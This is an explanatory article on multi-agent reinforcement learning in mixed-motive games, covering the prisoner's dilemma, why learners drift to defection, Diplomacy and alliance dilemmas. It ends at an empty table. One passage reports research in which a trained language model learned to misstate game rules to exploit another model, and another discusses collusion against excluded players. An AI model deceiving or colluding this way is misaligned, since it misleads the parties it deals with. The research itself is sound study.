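# Cooperative norms in multi-agent reinforcement learning: Diplomacy and other mixed-motive games

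## What is a mixed-motive game, and what counts as a cooperative norm?

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two fleets that fish the same waters both lose if the stock collapses, but each earns more this season by taking a bigger catch. Social scientists and biologists have studied these games for decades. Computer scientists now study them with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at the same time by trial and error, each adjusting its behaviour to increase its own reward. The main question is whether these agents come to cooperate and, if they do, whether something like a shared rule of conduct explains it. A popular test bed is Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer published in 1959, in which seven players fight over Europe and form alliances that the rules do not enforce.

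### Games and their payoffs

In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, the payoffs add up to a constant, so whatever one player gains the others lose. In a general-sum game the total can vary, and all players may gain or lose together. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "common-payoff games" for the opposite extreme from zero-sum games, where every player receives the same reward and the difficulty is coordinating and working out who contributed what. Mixed-motive games fall between these two extremes.

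*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses football to distinguish games with a single shared interest, mixed-motive games and social dilemmas. Team-mates who care only about winning share a single interest. If each also earns a bonus per goal, they still want the team to win, but each would also like to be the one who scores, so the game has mixed motives. If the bonus instead goes to the first player to score an own goal, each player's private incentive directly conflicts with the team's interest. This is a social dilemma, because each player gains by defecting (serving himself at the expense of the joint benefit), but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

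The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that pure conflict, as in chess and Go, hardly occurs in games with more than two players, because some pair nearly always has a reason to cooperate, if only against a third player. Common interest is also usual in games with two players and two actions each. Classifying these by how the players rank the outcomes gives 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Work on purely conflicting interests nevertheless received 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics, by the paper's rough keyword count.

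The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects in separate cells, and each suspect can cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by informing on them. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first, and higher payoffs are better.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
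| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs in the four cells total 6, 5, 5 and 2, so the game is general-sum. The row player earns more by defecting whatever the column player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same is true for the column player. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

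*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) gives the general conditions. Let R be the reward for mutual cooperation (here 3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), T the temptation to exploit a cooperator (5) and S the sucker's payoff (0). A game of this form is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S, or both. The condition 2R > T + S, here 6 > 5, excludes games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. T > R is called greed and P > S is called fear, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, has only fear, so a hunter who trusts his partner has no reason to hunt hare instead. Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, has only greed.

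### Learning, equilibrium and self-play

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no instructions on how to play. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. The agents of Leibo and colleagues use Q-learning, in which the agent estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the best it can expect from its new situation. For example, suppose an agent playing single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma estimates the value of cooperating at 2, then earns 3 by cooperating. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest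 estimate, but it sometimes acts at random because it might otherwise never learn the value of the alternatives. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor in these experiments is 0.99 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

In this procedure, each agent treats the other as part of an environment that changes during training, which is one reason ordinary learners in a social dilemma so often end up defecting. When a game lasts for many steps, cooperating is no longer a single action, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. A single shot doesn't make an agent a defector, so the researchers classified policies by how often they used the beam.

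An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. A player who switches to cooperation while the other defects drops from 1 to 0, whereas a player who switches to defection while the other cooperates rises from 3 to 5. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and a game may have several. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. Having several equilibria is not a problem in two-player zero-sum games because, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes, the solutions are interchangeable and carry a worst-case guarantee. A chess player with an equilibrium policy therefore doesn't need to know which one the opponent is using, while a driver needs to know which side the other driver will take.

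That difference matters for self-play, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues used the simplest form, in which one neural network played all seven powers and was updated using data from all seven. Self-play gives an agent unlimited opponents at its own level, and it has worked very well for chess and Go programs. But when a game has several equilibria, the copies tend to settle on the same one, so the agent never meets players who follow another. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) reported that most research on mixed-motive games had nonetheless relied on self-play or on training a fixed group of agents together.

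### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe in the years before the First World War. Each of the seven players commands a Great Power, and 34 of the provinces are supply centres. The number of centres a power controls after each autumn turn determines how many armies and fleets it may keep. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the first player to control 18 centres wins, but the surviving players may instead agree to share a draw. Chance plays no part after the players draw lots for their countries.

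In Diplomacy, players talk for half an hour before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may go to another room, bargain, threaten, spread rumours and put agreements in writing, but these agreements "do not bind" anyone. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time.

The talk matters because all units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so an army cannot drive out another without help. A unit helps by following a support order, which means it stays where it is and adds its strength to an attack on a province it could itself have moved into. The rulebook's simplest case looks like this, with A for army, S for "supports" and a dash for a move.

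| Power | Orders |
|---|---|
| France | A Marseilles–Burgundy; A Gascony S A Marseilles–Burgundy |
| Germany | A Burgundy holds |

France attacks Burgundy with a strength of two, Germany defends with one, and the German army has to retreat.

Both attacking armies here are French, but a unit may also support another player's unit, and the supported player can neither forbid nor compel this. Suppose the army in Gascony is Italian. France now depends on an order that it will not see until its own orders are final. If Italy promised support but ordered something else, France attacks with one army against one, and neither moves. A third player can also stop the attack by attacking Gascony from anywhere but Burgundy, which cancels the support even if the attack on Gascony fails. If the support holds, France gets the province, while Italy gives up its army's move for the turn. Two allies who trade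 such favours can both advance faster than either could alone, but each may do better still by accepting a favour and not returning it. The motives between any two players are therefore mixed, even though the usual scoring makes the game as a whole zero-sum. Lying is part of the game's design. The rulebook illustrates blocked moves with a Russian player who tells Germany that he will leave Prussia and then orders his army to stay.

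Diplomacy is a very large game, with between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal actions per turn, compared with fewer than a hundred in chess. Researchers distinguish full-press Diplomacy, in which players negotiate freely in private, from no-press Diplomacy, in which they cannot send messages. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, stress that the two are otherwise the same game, because players may take any legal action regardless of what they said beforehand. Game theorists call such non-binding communication cheap talk. Even players without messages can signal through their moves. For example, Paquette and colleagues observe that a support order can serve as an offer of alliance. Players reveal all their orders, so everyone can see who supported whom, but not why.

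### Convention, reciprocity, prosocial preference and norm

Suppose two trained agents support each other's armies turn after turn. This behaviour could have at least four causes, and writers have called all of them "cooperation".

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who keep a common stroke without ever having agreed on one. The philosopher David Lewis worked out the modern analysis in 1969. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses the common example of greetings. Shaking hands, bowing and kissing on the cheek all work, provided that a group settles on one. Nobody who expects the others to follow a convention has a reason to break it, even when unwatched. To look for conventions in trained agents, a researcher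 can repeat the training from different random starting points and then pair agents from separate runs. If agents do well with partners from their own run but badly with equally capable agents from other runs, they have probably learned a convention.

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Its best-known form in the prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Because reciprocity depends on what the partner did, an experimenter can test for it by replacing the partner with a script that defects once, at a chosen moment, and observing whether the agent retaliates and whether it returns to cooperation when the script does. An agent that supports its ally regardless of the ally's last move is not reciprocating, even if the result is peaceful.

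An agent has a prosocial preference if it gives weight to other agents' payoffs for their own sake. Suppose a player in the table above values its own payoff plus *w* times the other player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting 5, so the player cooperates only if *w* is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting 1 + *w*, so the player cooperates if *w* is above a quarter. A player with a *w* of one half would therefore cooperate with defectors and defect on cooperators, which is the opposite of reciprocity. Other payoffs give other thresholds, but a fixed concern for others is not the same as a readiness to return favours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) similarly criticises some early economic models of fairness because they explain a taste for equal incomes but not the person who cleans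 the shared bathroom only if his room-mates do. To detect a prosocial preference, an experimenter can change what the partner receives while keeping the agent's own payoffs and the partner's behaviour fixed. A self-interested agent has no reason to respond to that change.

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow and whose breach draws disapproval or punishment. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, described in the encyclopedia article, people follow a norm provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too, and may punish them if they don't. A norm differs from a convention in that people are tempted to break it. A driver gains nothing by keeping left when everyone else keeps right, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 by defecting when everyone else cooperates, and a norm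 has to outweigh that gain.

Bicchieri argues that a norm turns the dilemma into a coordination game. If a player who defects on a cooperator expects to lose 3, either through punishment or because they feel the others' expectations are legitimate, the 5 in the table becomes a 2, and mutual cooperation, at 3 each, becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, which is why norms can collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of an honest community into which a large group of thieves moves. In time nobody expects honesty, and nobody finds a reason to practise it. A laboratory experiment also suggests that norms depend on what people expect others to do. Bicchieri and Xiao asked people to divide money with a stranger after telling them what earlier participants had done, what earlier participants thought one should do, or both. Each kind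 of information influenced choices, but when the two conflicted, only the information about what others had done made a difference.

Norms are the hardest of the four to observe. Robert Axelrod, whose work on repeated games shaped the field, proposed a purely behavioural criterion, that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they do not. The encyclopedia article raises an objection that applies directly to learning agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma the only way to punish a defector is to defect, so an observer cannot tell whether a defection is an offence or a sanction. An experiment therefore needs a separate action that lowers another agent's payoff in response to a breach, and preferably a bystander who can use it. If an agent that lost nothing by a betrayal still gives up some of its own payoff to punish the betrayer, direct reciprocity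 does not explain the punishment. If different bystanders punish the same conduct, and newcomers conform after being punished, a norm becomes the most likely explanation.

Even that test can miss norms. When Chavez and Bicchieri let human bystanders adjust the payoffs of people who had just divided a sum of money, the bystanders tended to compensate the victims of unfair offers, and turned to punishment when they could not compensate. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunters went out alone so that nobody could oblige them to share their catch. Anyone counting acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no sharing norm, even though much of what they did was meant to avoid it. Researchers can ask people what they expect of each other, but a trained policy may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief about what others approve of. The case for a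 norm among artificial agents therefore has to rest mainly on how their behaviour changes when the partner, the audience or the penalty changes.

### Two senses of repeated play

Reciprocity and punishment both require some record of who did what. In game theory, repeated play normally means that the same players meet again and remember each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, models of reciprocal altruism need no more than this. If agents can identify one another and keep a record of past behaviour, reputations become possible, and a player known to be unfair can expect unfair treatment. Reinforcement learning always involves repetition, but not necessarily repeated play in this sense. An agent may play a million training games, and their results gradually reshape its policy. But if each game is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and nothing carries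 over, the agent has no record of how its partner behaved in the previous game and can't reward or punish that behaviour.

Defection earns less when the other player remembers it and responds. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns only 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. The same defector would earn 50 by playing one round with each of ten strangers who cooperate because they don't know its past.

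Diplomacy involves both kinds of repetition. Training runs through many separate games, and within each game the same seven powers deal with one another turn after turn, with every order on public record. An agent can use only the part of that record that its designers give it as input. Paquette and colleagues gave their network the current board and the orders from the latest movement phase, which they found was enough to infer the current relations between the powers. Such an agent can respond to a betrayal from last turn, but one from three game years earlier can influence it only through its effect on the current board.

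## Why does ordinary reinforcement learning tend towards mutual defection?

An agent with no record of its partner's behaviour has little reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so it unsurprisingly learns to defect. But learning agents often defect even when they remember earlier rounds and could retaliate, and when mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium. The main reason is that early in training neither agent retaliates against defection, so neither can learn from retaliation to cooperate.

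### The one-round game

Suppose the first player cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), the first player can expect

3*pq* + 0 × *p*(1 − *q*) + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + 1 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*.

Many learning algorithms estimate the slope of this payoff and adjust the policy in the direction that raises the payoff. The slope in *p* is −(1 + *q*), which lies between −1 and −2, so learning always pushes the first player towards defection, and by symmetry the second player too. The push is strongest against a full cooperator and weakest against a full defector.

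For example, suppose both players start with a one-half probability of cooperating and change it by a tenth of the slope at each update. The probability falls to 0.35, then 0.215, then 0.09, then zero. Each update would raise a player's payoff if the partner's probability stayed the same, but because both players update, each one's expected payoff falls from 2.25 to 1.93, 1.60, 1.27 and finally 1.

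The first player would gain much more if its partner cooperated more, since its payoff rises with *q* at a rate of 4 − *p*, which is at least 3. But it controls only *p*, which has no effect on *q* in a single round.

### What repetition makes possible

Now let the same two players meet repeatedly, with a discount factor of *d* per round. This factor can represent either impatience or the probability of another round. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that the two are equivalent for a risk-neutral player.

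The table shows what a player earns in each round against two different partners, both of which start by cooperating. One uses permanent retaliation, which economists call grim trigger. Once the player defects, this partner defects for ever. The other partner plays tit-for-tat.

| The player's plan | Against permanent retaliation | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3, 3, 3, 3, … |
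| Defect once, then cooperate | 5, 0, 0, 0, … | 5, 0, 3, 3, … |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5, 1, 1, 1, … |

Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). If the other player retaliates permanently, a defector does best to keep defecting, which earns 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2.

Tit-for-tat has a higher threshold because a player who defects can restore cooperation by accepting one bad round. That player gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3, so cooperating is at least as good if 3 + 3*d* ≥ 5, or *d* ≥ 2/3. If *d* is the chance of another round, games at the two thresholds last two and three rounds on average, so neither threshold is demanding. Two permanent retaliators are in equilibrium when *d* is at or above their threshold, and so are two tit-for-tat players when *d* is at or above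 theirs.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Defecting is the best reply to a partner who always defects, whatever the discount factor, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

The argument also requires that the players not know which round will be the last. Suppose both know they will play exactly ten rounds. No retaliation can follow the tenth, so both defect in it. Since they will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth and so on back to the first, so they defect in every round.

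Experimenters therefore usually hide which round is the last. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played thirty rounds but was told only that the game had a good chance of continuing. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) stated a 99 per cent chance of another round and stopped after 200. They also gave models identical records of past play but varied whether the instructions described a final round or a continuing game, and this changed the models' choices. A simpler learner whose only input is the previous pair of moves can't tell the last round from any other.

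### Why learners miss the cooperative equilibria

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) describes an early experiment in which Q-learning agents played against either a fixed tit-for-tat program or another learner. Every agent learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had much more trouble against another learner. The researchers attributed this to the other agent's learning, which kept changing the environment, and to its starting policy, which did not encourage cooperation as tit-for-tat does. Agents did best when they saw a longer history, stored their estimates in a lookup table instead of a recurrent neural network, and explored for longer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) reports that the agents in this experiment that had no memory of past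 moves always learned to defect.

The slope calculation helps explain the contrast. Suppose the partner is more likely to cooperate after the learner has cooperated than after it has defected, and call the difference between the two probabilities *r*. Cooperating now still costs the learner 1 + *q* in the current round. But it raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by *r*, and the learner's payoff rises by 4 − *p* for each unit of that probability. Counting only this next-round response, cooperating pays if

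*d* × *r* × (4 − *p*) > 1 + *q*.

A tit-for-tat partner has an *r* of 1. If both players are cooperating, *p* and *q* are also 1, and the condition becomes 3*d* > 2, which gives the threshold of 2/3 again. If two beginners each cooperate half the time and the discount factor is 0.9, cooperation is the better choice only if *r* is above 0.48. This means the partner must be over 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. Beginners that choose at random have an *r* of zero, so each one's best reply is to defect. Both drift towards defection before either has developed the retaliation that would stop them.

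Once both agents are defecting, neither can easily escape by changing only its own strategy. An agent that tries tit-for-tat against a constant defector loses 1 point in the opening round and gains nothing later. Reciprocity helps only if both agents learn it at about the same time, and nothing in independent learning coordinates this.

Researchers call an agent that ignores its partner's learning a naive learner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a pair of naive learners as its baseline. Each language model sees the rules and the latest pair of moves, and after each game it updates its own parameters as if the other model were a fixed part of the environment. Such an agent can learn that a particular partner retaliates, but it does not account for how its own behaviour influences what the partner later learns.

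Kasberger and colleagues measured how often Q-learners fail to learn an equilibrium with cooperation when one exists. In their game, two defectors each received 25, while a player who defected against a cooperator received 50 and the cooperator received 12. They tested three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with each of four discount factors between 0.5 and 0.95, and an equilibrium with cooperation exists in all but one of the twelve combinations. The agents remembered only the previous round and kept the same partner for up to a billion rounds of training. The researchers ran each combination 1,000 times.

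The agents failed most clearly with a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75. At that reward, the threat of permanent retaliation could sustain cooperation with a discount factor as low as 0.4, yet the agents cooperated in only 0.35 per cent of rounds. Human players in laboratory experiments cooperated in about 60 per cent. With these standard settings, people cooperated more than the agents in all twelve combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because people also have a lifetime's experience of cooperating and can guess at each other's intentions.

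Even when the agents cooperated, they often weren't reciprocating. When the reward for mutual cooperation was 48 and the discount factor was 0.9 or more, their most common strategy was to cooperate only if both players had just defected. Two agents using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. The strategy is easy to exploit and isn't an equilibrium. It disappeared when the agents changed partners within larger groups. Permanent retaliation then became common, though the agents still cooperated less than people did.

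### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a game with many steps, an agent has to learn whether to cooperate or defect and also how to do it, and either cooperation or defection may be much harder to learn than the other. The two games that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017 show how much this difference matters.

In the first, Gathering, an apple is worth 1 and grows back after a set delay. An agent hit twice by the beam leaves the game for a set time. Hitting someone earns nothing, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps under different delays. The agents shot often when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and seldom when apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early, and where further training changed the rate of shooting, it almost always raised it.

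To identify the type of dilemma, the researchers took policies trained in peaceful and in harsh conditions, paired them in every combination and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two table. Most of the tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed here is the temptation to remove a rival and take every apple, and fear is the worry about being the only agent that doesn't shoot. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

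In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection. A larger bonus for joint captures or a wider radius made the wolves hunt together more often. They learned two ways to do this: they met first and then hunted as a pair, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

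In both games, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more, contrary to what the theory of repeated games would lead one to expect. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of shooting comes only later, when the shooter can pick apples undisturbed. Patience favours cooperation if defection will be met with retaliation, but the policies in these experiments chose actions from the current view alone, with no record of who had shot first.

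Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how much skill each behaviour takes. In Gathering, picking apples peacefully hardly depends on the other agent, while hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes skill, while a lone wolf can ignore its partner. A two-by-two payoff table would not show this difference, because both games can produce the same prisoner's dilemma. The results also show that reinforcement learning does not always lead to defection. When apples in Gathering grew back fast enough, even the patient agents had nothing to gain by shooting and did not learn to do it.

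### Language models that start above the greedy level

All these agents began with no knowledge of their game. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, including writing about fairness and the prisoner's dilemma, so they might start with enough reciprocity to avoid mutual defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games.

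The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. The prompt did not name the game and labelled the moves A and B to make it harder for a model to rely on text about the game in its training data.

In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round without exchanging messages. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. Each proposes how many of each item to keep, and if their proposals for one type of item total more than ten, they share that type in proportion to what they asked for. Suppose Alice values books at 10, Bob values hats at 10, and everything else is worth 1. If each asks for all the items they value at 10 and half the balls, both earn 105. If both ask for everything, they earn 60 each. If Bob asks for everything while Alice asks only for the books and half the balls, he earns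 about 112 and she earns about 53. These payoffs make the round, taken on its own, another prisoner's dilemma.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and talk. Each player draws rock, paper or scissors and sees only their own hand. Each of ten coins is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players send one message each, propose how many coins to keep, and then see both hands and both proposals before the next round. They do best over time by reporting their hands truthfully and giving all the coins to the winner. The winner then earns 100 and the loser 0, so each player averages 50 if they win equally often. If both always ask for everything, the average is 27.5.

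Piche and colleagues trained the models by self-play in ten-round games, using a multi-agent form of group relative policy optimisation, a common method for training language models. The method compares the reward that followed a choice with the average in similar games and makes choices with above-average rewards more likely. Each side was trained to increase only its own reward. The discount factor was 0.9 in the first two games and 0.96 in the third, so in the prisoner's dilemma it was well above both the 1/2 and 2/3 thresholds.

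Every model converged to greedy play in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started with higher average rewards than mutual defection gives, but lost this advantage during training. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models' rewards rose above the greedy level for a while and then fell to it, while the Llama and Gemma models' rewards started low and went straight to that level. The agents in Split No-Comm learned to ask for the maximum of every item, including those they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other truthfully which hand they held, but still both asked for all ten coins.

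The fixed length of ten rounds doesn't seem to explain the collapse, because training on games of random length gave the same results. Letting agents play against stored earlier versions of themselves didn't help either. The evidence is strong for this kind of training, because the results were consistent across three model families and three games. The experiments used two-player games and fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights, and plain training was the baseline for the researchers' own method, Advantage Alignment.

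In a further run, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters trained in Trust-and-Split against a fixed partner, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The Qwen model did badly at first, but after about 150 training steps it began to exploit its partner, and the gap between their rewards widened. Sometimes it misstated which hand beats which, claimed the winning role and asked for the corresponding share, and GPT-5 nano accepted. Lying helped against a partner that believed the message and gave way, but it was of little use in self-play between agents that both took everything.

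The researchers set GPT-5 nano to low reasoning effort and, because of the cost of using it, ran this experiment with only one random seed. The experiment shows that a small model can be trained to exploit a commercial model that isn't learning. It doesn't show how often such training would succeed, or whether it would work against a stronger model or one that reasons for longer.

Training that doesn't use a game's payoffs can also lower cooperation. Liu and colleagues compared seven families of open language models after pretraining on text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. None of these stages was designed around the games in the study. Copies of each model then played one another, with up to forty past rounds in view. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the pretrained models cooperated in about 54 per cent of decisions, the fine-tuned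 ones in 13 to 16 per cent, and the final ones in 9 to 12 per cent. Most of the fall therefore came from fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards.

The pretrained models' 54 per cent cooperation rate may not have been cooperation in any strong sense, since it hardly changed when the researchers altered the benefit of giving. Showing the later models forty past rounds instead of two did not help them reciprocate. Averaged over six games, it reduced cooperation by about 8 percentage points after fine-tuning and 11 after the final stage. Sandholm and Crites had found that a longer history helped their Q-learners, so memory makes reciprocity possible without making it likely.

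### When ordinary learners cooperate

The tendency towards defection has exceptions. Waltman and Kaymak proved that even two Q-learners with no memory of past moves can settle on mutual cooperation, even though this is not an equilibrium for them. The proof assumes that an agent's estimate for each action is the last payoff it received from that action. It also assumes that the agent very rarely tries the action with the lower estimate, and tries it less often the worse it looks.

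Suppose both agents are defecting. Each has a stored payoff for cooperating of S, the sucker's payoff it received when it last cooperated, which is worse than the punishment P by P − S. To reach cooperation, both must try it by accident in the same round, and the chance of this depends on 2(P − S). If they are cooperating, each has a stored payoff for defecting of P, which is worse than the reward R by R − P, and a single accidental defection is enough to end the cooperation. In the long run, the agents therefore cooperate if R − P is greater than 2(P − S) and defect if it is smaller. With the payoffs used here, both quantities equal 2, which is exactly on the boundary.

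In simulations with less extreme assumptions, Waltman and Kaymak found cooperation in at least 48 of 50 runs when the payoffs for S, P, R and T were 0, 1, 9 and 10, but in none when they were 0, 3, 6 and 10. The results also depended on how the agents explored. Agents that tried a random action with a fixed low probability cooperated under the first set of payoffs in 48 runs at a learning rate of 0.05 and in none at a rate of 1. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* also attributes cooperation between two learners to the random fluctuations of learning. This kind of cooperation does not depend on a threat of retaliation, at least among agents that cannot remember what their partner did.

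Much more exploration also increased cooperation in the experiments of Kasberger and colleagues, but only where cooperation was already very attractive. With a discount factor of 0.95, their Q-learners cooperated slightly more than people did when the reward for mutual cooperation was 40 or 48, but 92 per cent of them always defected when it was 32.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative exception. Its agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and could base each move on all the previous rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen rules for responding to the previous round. Nothing identified the partner, so an agent had to infer from the moves whom it was facing. The agents learned to cooperate when trained with advantage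 actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which each agent maximises only its own reward, and also when trained with a new algorithm introduced in the paper.

Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the training setup at a time. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, which repeats the older result with newer methods. Agents that trained with the full variety of partners but received a description of each partner at the start also ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that has to work out what kind of partner it has learns to adapt during the game, and that others can then push it towards cooperation by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. When two such agents push each other, both become more cooperative.

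The experiments cover only one two-player game and small networks, but they are directly relevant to the condition derived above. Two agents that start out acting randomly have no reason to cooperate with each other, because neither responds to what the other does. In the mixed pool, each agent has a reason to become responsive even before the other learners do, because adapting already earns more reward against the simple programs. The stored opponents used by Piche and colleagues lacked this variety because they were all earlier versions of one agent that was becoming greedy.

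## Can cooperation last when the game as a whole is zero-sum?

Both players in the prisoner's dilemma do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but in a two-player zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another. If the payoffs always add up to 1, a deal that raises one player's share from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the other's to 0.4, so the other has a reason to refuse. Piche and colleagues make the same point when explaining why they study general-sum games. Diplomacy is also zero-sum under its usual scoring, but its players constantly form alliances because the game has more than two players, and two of them can both gain when a third loses.

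### What a third player changes

Players of a two-player zero-sum game don't need to trust each other either, because each has the worst-case guarantee mentioned earlier. By the minimax theorem, the two guarantees add up to the whole prize, so neither player can get more unless the other plays badly. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues point out in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) that the theorem has no general counterpart for three or more players. In those larger games, how well a player does depends on how the others treat one another.

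Suppose three players divide a prize of 1 by majority vote. An equal split gives each a third, but any two can outvote the other and take half each. The excluded player can then offer one of the two 0.6 and keep 0.4, which leaves both better off. The player who now has nothing can make a better offer in turn. Every division is open to such an offer, so players benefit from alliances but cannot rely on them to last.

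When two of the three players move from the equal split to a half each, their combined share rises from two thirds to 1, and the third player loses exactly what they gain. In any zero-sum game, allies may be honest, loyal and generous with each other, but their joint gain is always a loss to somebody outside the alliance. Similarly, two firms that keep a price-fixing agreement cooperate at their customers' expense. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes global cooperation, which includes all the players, from collusion at the expense of others. A researcher who only counts kept promises or supported attacks would miss this difference.

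### The alliance dilemma

Even a profitable alliance may be hard to form, because each partner may do better by defecting. Hughes and colleagues formalize this problem by holding the policies of all but two players fixed. The remaining two then face a two-player game whose payoffs need not sum to a constant, because the other players' payoffs can also change. If this smaller game is a social dilemma, the original game contains an alliance dilemma.

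Hughes and colleagues use the conditions for a social dilemma given earlier (R > P, R > S, and either greed or fear), but they treat 2R > T + S as optional and call a dilemma "strict" if it meets that condition.

To see how common such dilemmas are, they generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions each. They fixed one player's policy at each of eleven probabilities between 0 and 1 and checked the game that remained for the other two. In 54 per cent of the games, at least one of these policies put the other two players in a social dilemma, and 12 per cent of those dilemmas were strict. The dilemmas were more common when the fixed player was more predictable. We can't infer from such small random games how often the problem arises in a game like Diplomacy, but it can arise in games that weren't designed to produce it.

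Two simple three-player games show how this works. In both, each player gets a third of the reward if all three choose the same action. In Matching, a player who chooses differently from the other two gets nothing, and the others get half each. In Odd One Out, the player who differs gets everything.

Suppose a stubborn third player always chooses A. In Matching, the other two should both choose B, which leaves the stubborn player with nothing. In Odd One Out, they cooperate by choosing A, because if both choose B, the stubborn player is the odd one out and wins. The table shows what one of the two potential allies earns.

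| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Cooperates alone (S) | Defects alone (T) | Both defect (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
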